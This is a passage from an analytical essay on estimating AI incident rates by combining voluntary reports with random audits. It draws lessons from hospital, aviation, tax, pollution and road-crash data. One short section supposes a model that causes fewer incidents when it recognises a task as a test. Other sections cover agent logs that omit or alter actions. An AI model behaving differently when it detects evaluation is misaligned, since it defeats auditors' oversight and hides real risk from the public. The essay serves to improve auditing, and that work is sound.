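| Complete cases only | 0.753 | 0.748 to 0.759 |
| Regression assuming MAR | 0.734 | 0.728 to 0.740 |
| Multiple imputation | 0.656 | 0.604 to 0.709 |

Model 1 gives a lower hospitalisation rate than the complete cases, and Model 2 gives a higher one. The Model 2 estimate is right only if about 80% of the patients without a record were in hospital, compared with 75% of those with one. This could have happened if overwhelmed hospitals neglected their paperwork. But hospital staff also had more opportunity to complete a form than staff at a clinic that tested someone and sent them home, which would make the hospitalisation rate lower among patients without a record.

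Other parts of the application are open to question. Both models assume that race and hospitalisation are either both recorded or both missing, and Wang and colleagues removed 47,618 patients from the March 2020 data to match this assumption. Both also assume that the 46% of gaps in the 2023 data are unrelated to race among patients in the same county. No source gives the true hospitalisation rate for these patients, so the application shows how much the choice of model affects the results but not which model is more accurate.

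### Two models that fit the same data

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether race or hospitalisation caused the gaps. The flag example shows why. Model 1 can use the same returns and the same audit. Its incident rates are 160/700 for flagged systems and 40/4,900 for the others, so its estimate is

0.17 × 22.9% + 0.83 × 0.8% = 4.6%

Under Model 1, operators of flagged systems file a report with probability 41%, and other operators with probability 59%. Under Model 2, operators with an incident file a report with probability 20%, and other operators with probability 60%. Both models reproduce every number the analyst can observe, but Model 1 implies 456 incidents and Model 2 implies 1,000.

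Each model fits perfectly because it has five unknowns and only five independent numbers to match. The returns and the audit provide the five numbers: the four kinds of return, as shares of the register, and the flag rate. Three of the unknowns describe how flags and incidents occur together, and the other two are the filing probabilities.

A flag with three levels would allow a limited test of Model 2, which would then have three equations for two weights. If no pair of weights satisfied all three, at least one of the model's assumptions would be false. If a pair did, Model 2 could still be wrong, because operators' reactions to the flags could happen to produce numbers that satisfy the equations. Model 1 would fit almost any result because it would have a separate filing probability for each level.

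A direct test of the exclusion in Model 2 would check whether operators report flagged and unflagged incidents equally often. *Causal Inference With Outcome-Dependent Missingness And Self-Censoring* (2023) points out that this is impossible in general because it requires the missing outcomes. Model 1 has the same difficulty. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (Nabi and Bhattacharya, 2022) notes that researchers often cannot test whether a variable affects its own missingness. The choice between the models therefore has to be based on evidence about how operators decide what to file, such as interviews with compliance staff or records of who opened the alerts.

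### Databases that hold only incidents

Most AI incident databases accept no null returns, so R = 1 implies Y = 1, and neither model works with such data.

In Model 1, the incident rate among filers is 100% for both flagged and unflagged systems. The model applies that rate to silent deployments with the same flag status, which gives an estimated incident rate of 100% for the whole register.

Model 2 fails because a deployment without an incident has no chance of filing. Li and Mu's version of the shadow variable method requires every unit's probability of being observed to lie strictly between 0 and 1, whatever its outcome. Here that probability is 0 when Y = 0, so the weight w₀ would be infinite and the odds ratio is undefined. The relevance condition does not hold either, because Y is always 1 among filers and M therefore cannot be related to it.

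The 200 incident reports alone still show that the software flags 80% of incidents, but they don't show how often it raises false alarms. If there were no false alarms, the 1,700 flagged systems would imply 1,700/0.8 = 2,125 incidents. If nearly all the flags were false alarms, there might be only the 200 incidents that operators reported. The incident rate could therefore be anywhere from 2% to about 21%, even if the exclusion holds.

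One fix is to collect null returns. The scheme would not need many, because Model 2 uses them mainly to measure the false alarm rate. With 540 null returns instead of 5,400, in the same proportions, the standard error in the flag example would rise only from 2.4 to about 2.9 percentage points. But the exclusion would have to hold for null returns too. If operators with a false alarm preferred not to file, perhaps to avoid questions about it, the scheme would underestimate the false alarm rate and overestimate the incident rate.

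Another option is to treat known incidents as the units and estimate the share that caused injury. Suppose a regulator has files on 1,000 incidents but only 400 state whether anyone was injured. Now Y = 1 if someone was injured, and the 400 complete files contain both values of Y. A language model could score the text of all 1,000 files for signs of injury, which would provide a shadow variable without any audit. The exclusion would require that, among files with the same true answer, the score is unrelated to whether the investigator recorded that answer. A detailed file might both get a more accurate score and be more likely to contain the answer, so X should probably include the file's length. The estimate would not cover incidents missing from the regulator's files, so it could not replace the incident rate.

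The third repair is to return to audits that record the incidents themselves, which need neither null returns nor an exclusion. These audits can also check whether the flag was a valid shadow variable. In the case where operators reported 24% of flagged incidents and 4% of the others, flags appear on 96% of reported incidents but only 76% of unreported ones. An audit of 500 deployments would find about 40 unreported incidents, enough that auditors would be likely to detect a difference of that size. If flags were about equally common on reported and unreported incidents, auditors would be somewhat justified in using the cheaper flag checks in later years, as long as operators did not change how they respond to flags.

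## How audits miss incidents

In the examples so far, the auditors had a complete list of deployments, every operator cooperated, and the auditors made no mistakes. Real audits meet none of these conditions. Tax authorities and pollution regulators have long encountered the resulting errors, some of which can halve an estimate.

### Deployments the auditors never reach

An audit sample can only represent the deployments on the list it comes from. New York City publishes an annual report on the algorithmic tools its agencies use, but relies on the agencies to declare them, according to City & State (2026). The city said its March 2026 report documented a record number of tools. Agencies may be using more tools or declaring more of the ones they already had, and a rising incident count is ambiguous in the same way.

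Suppose the register of 10,000 deployments omits another 2,000, and 12% of those had an incident. The audit would estimate 600 incidents and a rate of 6%, when the true figures are 840 and 7%. Voluntary reports can expose this problem, because some will concern unregistered deployments. But they are a poor guide to how many incidents the audit missed, because operators that avoid the register probably avoid reporting too. If 30 reports about unregistered deployments arrived and the analyst applied the usual reporting probability of one in five, the estimate would be 150 extra incidents instead of 240.

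Refusals cause similar trouble among registered deployments. Of the 494 audited deployments that had sent no report, suppose 94 refuse to let the auditors in, and 12 of the 24 unreported incidents happened at those 94. The auditors find the other 12 at the 400 deployments that cooperate. If the analyst treats refusal as random, the estimate is

120 + 9,880 × 12/400 ≈ 416

instead of 600, and the reporting probability looks like 29% instead of 20%. The incident rate was 13% among those that refused and 3% among the rest, but the auditors saw only the 3%. Reweighting by sector would help only if the refusals were missing at random (MAR) given the sector.

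Severe penalties do not guarantee cooperation. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit, and the regulator can close a plant that fails to do so or cut off its water and electricity. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) followed 473 of these plants. In 2009, 28% submitted no audit report, and in 2010, 33% submitted none. Some had closed, changed their products or disputed that the rule covered them, and others risked the penalty. The regulator also had no definitive list of the plants the rule covered. The researchers started with 633 plants and removed 160 once they had better information.

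In one study of a reform to plant audits, some plants did not submit reports. To check whether the missing reports distorted the results, the researchers reweighted the plants that did submit to resemble all plants on characteristics known beforehand. This lowered the estimated reduction in false audit results from 23 to 19 percentage points. The reweighting could not correct for differences nobody had recorded.

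Audits that need the operator's consent will probably miss more incidents. New York City's Local Law 144 is nominally compulsory but leaves employers much choice. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the world's first law to require companies to carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have needed a yearly independent check of whether the tool disadvantages people by sex, race or ethnicity. The law applies only if a tool "substantially assist[s] or replace[s]" human decisions. Jacob Metcalf, who co-wrote a study of the law, says employers have "almost unlimited discretion" to decide whether it covers them, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024).

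By early November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) had found published audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. Some of the other companies may not use a covered tool in New York, but outsiders cannot tell which. An average over the published audits therefore covers only employers that decided the law applied to them and complied.

The best remedy for refusals is to draw a second random sample from the refusers, with auditors having enough money or legal power to examine every deployment in it. If they examined 30 of the 94 refusers and found four incidents, they would estimate 12.5 incidents among all the refusers, and the estimated total would be about 611. If some of the 30 also refused, the same problem would remain on a smaller scale.

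### Missed incidents and false alarms

Suppose instead that every operator cooperates, but the auditors find only half of the unreported incidents, 12 instead of 24. The estimate becomes

120 + 9,880 × 12/494 = 360

and operators seem to have reported 33% of incidents instead of 20%. The worse the auditors are at finding incidents, the more complete the voluntary reports appear.

False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate, and even a low rate matters. About 9,400 deployments on the register had no incident. If auditors wrongly record an incident at 1% of them, they add about 94 false incidents to the estimate, equal to nearly a fifth of the 480 real unreported ones.

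*Detection probability* is the chance that an audit finds an incident that did occur. If analysts know it and the false alarm rate, they can correct for both errors. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* applies the standard formula for imperfect disease tests:

true share = (observed share − false alarm rate) / (detection probability − false alarm rate)

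With a detection probability of 50% and a false alarm rate of 1%, the auditors would record incidents at about 3.4% of the unreported deployments. The two errors partly cancel, so the uncorrected total would be 454. The formula gives a true share of 4.9%, which recovers the 480 unreported incidents and the total of 600. But the correction makes the estimate less precise, with a standard error of about 163 incidents, compared with 93 if the auditors made no mistakes.

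The corrected total also depends heavily on the assumed false alarm rate. It would be 788 if the analyst wrongly assumed no false alarms, and 404 if the analyst assumed a rate of 2%. An error in the detection probability matters less here, since assuming 60% instead of 50% gives 519.

Manufacturers of disease tests publish their tests' error rates, but AI auditors would have to measure their own. They could plant known incidents in the records of some test deployments and count how many the audit finds, although planted incidents may be easier to spot than real ones. A second team could re-examine a random part of the sample more slowly and thoroughly. Auditors could also compare their findings with someone else's records, such as a cloud provider's logs.

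### Random tax audits in the United States

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of individual tax returns to estimate how much tax people fail to report. The IRS's *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016* describes a 1976 study which showed that these audits miss a great deal. Auditors worked without the forms that employers, banks and others file about people's income, and the IRS then compared those forms with the audit results. Of the unreported income shown on the forms, auditors had missed $2.28 for every $1.00 they found.

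The auditors had therefore detected about 30% of it. The IRS began multiplying the income that auditors found without such forms by 3.28. This assumes that auditors are equally good at finding income that nobody else reports, such as cash payments to a builder. The assumption is hard to check because there are no forms to compare with the auditors' findings.

In the late 1980s, Jonathan Feinstein developed a different method, *detection-controlled estimation*, which infers what auditors missed from differences in how much they find. The amount an auditor finds depends on how much income is unreported and on the auditor's skill. If some auditors consistently find more than others on similar returns, they are probably better at detection. The IRS estimates what a hypothetical best auditor would have found on each return and raises the other auditors' results accordingly.

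Two teams could apply this method to AI incidents by each auditing half of the 494 unreported deployments. If each half contains 12 incidents, and team A finds ten while team B finds five, the unadjusted total is 120 + 15 × 20 = 420. Raising team B's count to match team A's gives 520, which is closer to the true total of 600 but still too low, because team A missed two incidents. With counts this small, the gap between the teams could also be luck.

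The adjustment nearly doubles the estimate of tax lost to underreporting by individuals. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), from the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the random audits for 2014–2016 implied an average loss of $145 billion a year, which detection-controlled estimation raised to $278 billion. The estimate for sole proprietors, who run unincorporated businesses on their own, rose from $34 billion to $80 billion.

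IRS officials told GAO that they do not know whether the adjusted figures are too high or too low. If every auditor misses a certain kind of underreporting, so does the hypothetical best auditor, and the estimate is too low. If some auditors find violations where there are none, the method may count their errors as real violations and raise everyone else's results to match. Repeating some audits with different auditors would help show how large these errors are, but the IRS cannot audit the same taxpayer twice.

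The agency ran a pilot in which specialists in wealthy taxpayers and the examiners who normally carry out the random audits independently reviewed the same returns, all with incomes above $30 million. The two groups generally identified different possible problems. The regular examiners may therefore share blind spots that comparing their reviews with one another would not reveal.

Detection-controlled estimation also needs a lot of data, generally at least 15 returns per auditor with the same type of income. The IRS sampled about 45,000 returns for 2001 but expects to sample about 4,000 a year in future, and its officials say the smaller samples may cause difficulties. An audit of 500 AI deployments would be smaller still, so it could support the method only if a few teams did all the auditing.

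### Auditors paid by the plants they inspect

Auditors may also fail to report what they find, or avoid looking. Plants in Gujarat normally choose and pay their own auditors. An audit cost about 24,000 rupees on average, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, would cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often did not take all the required measurements.

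The researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 plants to a reformed system for two years. They chose an auditor at random for each of these plants and paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to these *backchecks*. Near the end of the study, the colleges also took unannounced readings at a sample of plants under the old system.

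Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of backcheck readings exceeded it. Auditors put 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but only 19% of backcheck readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

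These results imply that auditors reported about 35% as many violations as the backchecks found under the old system, and about 86% under the reformed one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and their reports became more accurate at the plants under the reformed system, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors. The experiment tested the reforms only as a package, so it did not measure how much each contributed.

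If AI auditors found only 35% of unreported incidents, the estimate in the running example would be 288 incidents instead of 600, and the estimated reporting probability would be 42%. Selecting deployments at random would not prevent this error. A regulator could reduce it by choosing and paying the auditors itself, and could measure the remaining error by repeating a random share of the audits.

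### Two reviews of 32 bias audits

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an assessment of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 bias audits that companies had posted and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 audits and identified at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

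If all 17 were real, the department found at most about 6% of the problems. But the Comptroller called them potential problems, so its staff may have applied a lower threshold, and several may come from one company. The cases also concern compliance with the law, not harm to job applicants. Two official reviews of the same documents can therefore differ by a factor of 17, and we can't tell from the comparison which count is more accurate.

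The Comptroller attributed the gap partly to the department's failure to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. Complaints could not make up for the weak reviews, because 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department.

### Incomplete logs

An auditor of an AI agent usually has to rely on a log written by the agent's own harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and records what happens. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software. In 19 of 28 runs of SWE-agent, a widely used harness, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made. Across several harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and these looked as complete as the others.

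The researchers also changed one detail in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to say which records somebody had altered.

| Reviewer | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

The columns correspond to the detection probability and the false alarm rate, although spotting an altered record differs from spotting an incident. If auditors had the same rates for incidents as Claude Sonnet 5 has for altered records, they would find about 12 of the 24 unreported incidents in the running example and raise about 24 false alarms.

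Comparing the harness's own record with a second log, kept outside the harness, worked much better. Dai and colleagues identified 64 of 66 altered records this way and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered ones. Requiring an independent log may therefore improve AI audits more than hiring more careful readers.

### Counting actions that no log recorded

If an agent has several incomplete logs, an analyst can use capture-recapture to estimate how many actions are missing from all of them. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested this in five studies and set the main criteria in advance. The most realistic study replayed recorded agent sessions on a system whose logs actually lost entries. Each run had between 316 and 353 actions, and on average about 7% of them appeared in no log. A separate tally, which the estimator did not use, gave the true count.

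The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, or 97%. But Theodoro had planned 300 runs and excluded 23 for technical faults, mostly when the laptop running them had gone to sleep or was low on battery. If those 23 count as failures, the success rate drops to 269 of 300, or just under 90%, which does not show that the method met its 90% target.

These exclusions pose the same problem as refusals, and Theodoro followed them up in a similar way. Twenty of the 23 excluded runs left full records, and the interval contained the true count in 19 of those 20. This suggests that the exclusions did not make the result look much better than it was. The runs also drew on the same 216 recorded sessions, so they were not fully independent, and they all came from one experimental system.

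The method worked because one of the three records, unlike the two logs, showed the state of the system at the end of the run. Without that record, the interval contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the same actions tended to be missing from both logs.

In a simulation where the chance of losing a record depended on the type of action, interval coverage fell to 18.7%. The intervals were barely wider than before, so an analyst could not have detected the failure from the output. Theodoro lists six conditions for trusting the estimate and concludes that an analyst can check them only by reviewing how the system and its logs work.

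Missing records can also bias a random audit. Choosing deployments at random prevents selective reporting from biasing which ones are audited, but it does not correct for selective logging within them. If harmful actions are less likely to be logged than harmless ones, auditors will underestimate the incident rate however many deployments they examine.

### Definitions, labels and matching

Auditors and database editors may also disagree about what counts as an incident, which can make underreporting look worse than it is. Suppose the auditors include near misses but the database does not, and ten of the 24 unreported incidents are near misses. The auditors would estimate 600 incidents and a reporting probability of 20%. Under the database's definition, there were 400 incidents, and operators reported 30% of them.

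Software can apply one definition consistently and still give misleading labels. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong answer 15% of the time. They compared automatic labels of the agents' behaviour with human review. Agreement was weakest on whether an agent had checked a result, with a kappa of 0.29 (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agents often replaced a wrong value without using the calculator again, and the software recorded no check.

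Some runs also stopped before the agent had finished. One model failed to give a correct answer in ten of 30 runs, and all ten had reached the step limit. An incident audit would need a rule for such runs, because auditors cannot tell whether the agent would have caused harm if it had continued.

Errors in matching audited incidents to reports also distort the estimate. Overlooking two matches raises it from 600 to about 638, as shown earlier. If auditors instead wrongly link two unreported incidents to reports about other deployments, the estimate falls to about 562.

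In Theodoro's simulations, poor matching made the estimates less reliable. With exact identifiers, the 95% intervals contained the true count about 95% of the time in both test environments. When the analyst matched records by each action's effect, coverage fell to 89% in one environment and 40% in the other, because different actions can have the same effect. When 5% of the entries in every log were duplicates, coverage fell to 9%. AI incident reports have both problems, since several reports often describe the same event and two failures of the same chatbot can sound almost identical.

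### Tests that a model recognises

Auditors could test a system on new tasks instead of reading old logs. They would then depend less on the operator's records, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently than in ordinary use. Suppose a model causes an incident in 2% of ordinary tasks but only 0.5% of those it recognises as tests, and it recognises 60% of the auditors' tasks. The auditors would measure a rate of 1.1%, and running more tasks would not bring their estimate closer to 2%.

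Plants in Gujarat had a similar opportunity. They knew the date of each audit in advance, so they could switch on pollution-control equipment or run their boilers at a lower load that day. The backcheckers came unannounced. For AI systems, the closest equivalent to an unannounced visit is a random sample of ordinary use. It contains no test to recognise, but auditors again need complete logs.

Auditors could also rerun tasks from real use as tests. If the reruns produced fewer incidents than the originals, the model might be detecting that they are tests. The difference could also have other causes, such as a change in the tools or data available to the model.

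### When operators expect an audit

Operators may report more incidents if they expect an audit, and the effect on the estimate depends on when they learn that they have been selected. Suppose the 500 selected operators find out before the reporting deadline and report 18 of their 30 incidents instead of six. The other operators still report 114, so the database now holds 132 reports. Auditors find only 12 unreported incidents among the 482 selected deployments that sent no report, and the combined estimate is

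132 + 9,868 × 12/482 ≈ 378

instead of 600. The selected deployments no longer represent the others, because the warning changed what their operators reported. The audit-only estimate is still 30/500, or 6%, so a large gap between the two estimates would be a warning sign. Holding the lottery after the reporting deadline avoids this bias.

A general announcement that some deployments will be audited can make comparisons between years misleading, although it does not bias the estimate for that year. Suppose there are 600 incidents every year, and operators report 120 of them before audits begin and 240 once they know that one deployment in 20 will be audited. Analysts would correctly estimate from the first audit that 40% of incidents are reported. If they applied that figure to the previous year's 120 reports, they would estimate 300 incidents, half the true number.

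Audits can also change the incident rate itself. In Gujarat, plants under the reformed audit system reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the plants with the highest readings reduced it most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for those plants, so they had the strongest reason to respond to accurate audits. An AI incident rate measured under a strict audit scheme might likewise be lower than the rate before the scheme began or in places without one.

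US tax data suggest that independent records may have a similar effect on honesty. According to GAO, people misreport about 1% of income when employers or other third parties report substantial information about it, but about 55% when there is little or no such reporting. Third-party reporting may not explain the whole gap, because wages and business income also differ in other ways. Still, an AI operator has less to gain from leaving an incident out of its report if it knows a cloud provider holds a second log. An operator that holds the only log could record less if it expects an audit, unless the rules specify what it must record and how long it must keep those records.

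## Voluntary reports compared with random samples in other fields

In US hospitals, airlines and road safety, researchers have been able to compare selective incident reports with a random sample covering similar events. The comparisons differ mainly in how researchers established that an incident had happened and whether they could trace it to a report.

| | Hospitals | Aviation | Roads |
|---|---|---|---|
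| Selective reports | hospitals' internal incident reports | voluntary reports to NASA | police crash reports |
| Random sample | 780 patients (2008) and 770 patients (2018) | over 25,000 interviews with airline pilots (2001–2004) | 32,734 telephone respondents (2009–2010) |
| Frame | Medicare patients discharged in October | a public register of pilots | landline and mobile numbers |
| Unit | harm event during a hospital stay | safety event that a pilot experienced | crash in the previous 12 months |
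| Evidence of an incident | physicians' review of medical records | the pilot's memory | the respondent's memory |
| Traced to reports one by one? | yes, by the hospitals | no | no |
| Share reported | 14%, then 35–51% | unknown | about 71% |

### Harm to hospital patients

Hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, must track harm to patients. Many do this by asking staff to file incident reports. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) measured how much harm these reports miss.

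Its reviewers took a random sample of 780 of the roughly one million Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. They first screened the medical records for warning signs, such as a diagnosis that was absent on admission or a return to hospital within 30 days. Physicians then read the 420 cases with at least one sign and identified 302 harm events. They classed 128 as adverse events, most of which had results such as a longer stay, permanent injury or death. The other 174 needed treatment but did no lasting damage.

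HHS OIG sent each of the 195 hospitals involved a description of the patient, the stay and the event, and asked whether an incident reporting system had captured the event. Hospitals answered for 293 events and had captured 40 of them, or about 14%, with a 95% interval of 10% to 18%. Including the nine unanswered events would change the share only slightly, to 13% if hospitals had captured none of them or 16% if they had captured all nine.

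In the running example, the equivalent figure is the six reported incidents out of the 30 that auditors found. This calculation needs only the random sample, so nobody had to collect every incident report in the country.

Staff were no more likely to report severe harm than milder harm. Hospitals had captured 13% of the adverse events, 14% of the events that caused temporary harm, and only two of the 18 events that ended in permanent disability or death. Reporting varied much more by type of event. Staff had reported all five falls that caused an injury but none of the 24 cases in which a patient received too much intravenous fluid. Administrators told HHS OIG that a fall, which happens at one moment, is easier to identify than harm that develops over days, such as a blood clot.

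HHS OIG also asked why staff had not reported the other events. Administrators said that for 62% of all events, staff probably did not see anything reportable. The most common explanations were that nobody had made an obvious error (12%), the harm was an expected side effect (12%) or the harm was slight (11%). Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually report, and administrators suspected that staff had lacked time or assumed a colleague would file the report.

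Managers gave these explanations about two years after the events, so they are partly guesswork. The managers did not cite fear of blame or lawsuits, but they had little reason to mention it. The 14% figure does not depend on whether the explanations are right.

The 14% estimate depends on the medical records. Physicians cannot find harm that nobody wrote down, and staff who record an event there are probably also more likely to report it. The true share captured may therefore be below 14%. But HHS OIG notes that hospitals may have lost some reports or withheld them because of concerns about liability, which would make 14% too low.

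HHS OIG repeated the study with 770 patients discharged in October 2018, who had experienced 299 harm events. Hospitals answered for 266 of these events, of which they had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%. For the remaining 16%, the answers did not show whether the hospital had captured the event, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The title of HHS OIG's report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), is therefore easy to misread as saying that hospitals captured the other half. They captured between 35% and 51% of the events they answered for, or between 31% and 57% of all events if the 33 without answers may or may not have been captured. The hospitals answered in 2023, about five years after the events, which may be why so many cases were unclear.

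HHS OIG considers the higher capture rate a sign of improvement since the first study. However, the second study counted an event as captured if any surveillance system picked it up, including systems that do not rely on staff reports. Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals found 54% of the captured events through medical record reviews and 40% through real-time patient monitoring. Staff may therefore be no more willing to file reports than they were in 2008.

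Hospitals missed events for similar reasons. Staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm and found 20% hard to distinguish from the patient's illness, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. They conceded that they should have captured 8%. More severe events were again no more likely to be in the hospitals' systems.

Far fewer events reached an outside authority. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events, but hospitals confirmed reporting only five. Two of the events they did not report to state authorities had contributed to a patient's death. In the first study, hospitals had told state authorities about three of the 293 events, although state rules covered 35. The estimated reporting probability in that study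 would be 14% from the hospitals' own systems but 1% from the states' databases. An audit of AI incidents could reveal a similar gap between what operators record internally and what they publish.

Some of the failures to report resulted from disagreements about facts. One hospital did not report an infection because its staff believed the patient already had it on admission. HHS OIG's physicians concluded from the patient's records that it had developed more than three days after admission.

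### NASA's pilot survey

Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can voluntarily report unsafe events to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which had been running for about 30 years by 2009. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009) explains that these reports cannot give reliable rates. In 2006, for example, reports of pilots using the wrong runway rose sharply after a fatal accident of that kind in Kentucky. The rise probably happened because the publicity led pilots to report a larger share of these mistakes.

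NASA began the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS) in 1997 to measure how often safety events occurred, which could not be determined from the voluntary reports. From 2001 to 2004, interviewers telephoned airline pilots drawn at random each quarter from a public register. They asked how many hours and flights each pilot had flown recently, and how often the pilot had experienced events such as bird strikes, engine failures and severe turbulence. Analysts could then divide the events by the hours flown.

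The survey selected pilots at random, so it did not depend on them coming forward, but they could still report only what they had noticed and remembered. The survey was about a quarter complete before the project team decided how far back its questions should go. GAO says that analysts would need to check whether answers covering different periods can be combined.

The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) found that the sample also included too many pilots of wide-body aircraft and too few of small ones, because of the register used and the criteria for selecting pilots from it. It reported that the contractor had no good telephone number for 9,480 of 52,570 pilots (18%).

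Surveying pilots can also inflate event rates, because several pilots can witness the same event. Suppose that every aircraft has two pilots, who notice and remember everything, and that 100 engine failures and 100 near-collisions occur in a million flight hours. Together the pilots fly two million hours and report 200 engine failures, so the survey correctly gives 100 per million hours. But each near-collision involves two aircraft and four pilots, so the pilots report 400 near-collisions and the survey gives 200 per million hours. An analyst could correct this by dividing by the number of witnesses, but the survey made that difficult because it did not link events to particular aircraft, in order to protect pilots' privacy.

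These problems led to a dispute over whether anyone should use the survey's rates. The project's researchers began to put less emphasis on the rates and more on trends that other data could help explain. Working groups of aviation specialists met to assess the results, but they never had access to the raw data and disbanded before reaching agreement. After an Associated Press report in October 2007, NASA was criticised for how it had closed the project.

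Two official reviews followed in 2009. According to SpaceNews, the National Research Council concluded that the survey was so flawed that its results should not be used to assess the safety of US air travel. GAO judged the project more favorably, calling it a successful proof of concept whose planning and design followed accepted survey practice, but said that the data would need several adjustments and that nobody had established the accuracy of the rates. The reviews disagreed more about the quality of the project than about whether its existing figures were ready to use.

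The survey ended because it had no permanent owner. NASA had paid to develop the method and expected another organisation, possibly the Federal Aviation Administration, to run it. In January 2007 it gave a web version to the Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, which did not plan to continue the survey as NASA had designed it. Planned surveys of controllers, mechanics and flight attendants never began.

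The two NASA sources provide no reporting probability. The database of voluntary reports is anonymous and the survey did not identify flights, so a researcher could not check whether an engine failure that a pilot described by telephone was also in the database. Dividing the number of voluntary reports by the survey's estimated total would give an average reporting probability without matching, but only if both sources defined events in the same way and the survey's total was right. By 2009, nobody had compared the survey with other data sources in enough detail to find out whether the total was right.

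### Crashes that the police never record

Official US crash statistics come mainly from police reports, which omit many minor crashes. NHTSA's *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2015) estimated how many they omit. Interviewers called random landline and mobile numbers between December 2009 and May 2010 and asked people about crashes in the previous 12 months. The 32,734 respondents described 2,299 crashes.

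After weighting, 29.3% of these crashes had not been reported to the police, with a 95% interval of 26.7% to 31.9%. The share was 35.6% for crashes that only damaged vehicles and 15.4% for crashes in which the respondent was hurt. Among injured pedestrians it was about half, although the survey included only 53 such cases. The median repair cost was $762 for unreported crashes and about $2,000 for reported ones. Drivers had told an insurer about more than half of the crashes they did not report to the police.

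The narrow interval reflects only sampling error. The survey's reported response rates were 37% for the screening questions and 15% for the crash interviews. People who hid a crash from the police may also have been reluctant to describe it to a telephone interviewer.

The survey also sampled people instead of crashes, so a crash involving four adults was about four times as likely to be included as one involving a lone driver. A similar survey in 1981 found that drivers were less likely to report single-car crashes. If this was still true in 2010, the survey probably underestimated the share of crashes that go unreported.

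The largest uncertainty is whether respondents knew what the police had recorded. The 2010 survey did not check their answers against police files, but the 1981 survey did. It found almost no police reports for crashes that respondents called unreported, but it also found none for about half of the crashes they said had been reported. Some of those missing reports may have been in files that were hard to search. But if half of the "reported" crashes in the 2010 survey were also missing from police files, the unreported share would be about 65% instead of 29%.

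NHTSA also describes a study that did not rely on memory. Researchers put cameras in the vehicles of 109 drivers around Washington, DC, and recorded 82 crashes, of which 15 were reported, a reporting probability of 18%. However, 49 of the 82 were minor events, such as hitting a kerb, that probably did not meet the threshold for a police report. Excluding them raises the probability to 45%, assuming that none of them was among the 15 reported. The drivers were not a national random sample, but their results show how much a reporting probability can depend on the definition of an incident.

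### Automated vehicles and human drivers

Under-reporting matters when researchers ask whether automated vehicles crash less often than human drivers. Operators of automated vehicles must tell NHTSA about crashes far too minor for most drivers to report to the police. Comparing all of these crashes with police records would make automated vehicles look much worse than they are. To correct for this, researchers can raise their estimate of the human crash rate to include unreported crashes, or count only the automated-vehicle crashes that the police would normally record.

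Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, took the second approach for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They read the operators' descriptions of 736 crashes on public roads and judged 159 of them (22%) likely to be police-reportable, according to Carrier Management (2026). Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years, as Smart Cities Dive reports.

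If the human rate includes only crashes in police files, and the Waymo count includes every crash that met the same threshold, the human rate is too low. Dividing the human rate by the share of human crashes that appear in police files corrects this. The next table shows how the correction would change the comparison. The calculations are illustrations, not results from the IIHS study.

| Human crashes missing from police files | Source of the assumption | Corrected human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate compared with it |
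|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no correction | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| 29.3% | 2010 survey | 5.74 | 78% lower |
| 47% | 1981 survey | 7.66 | 83% lower |
| 65% | 2010 survey, if half of the "reported" crashes were not in police files | 11.5 | 89% lower |

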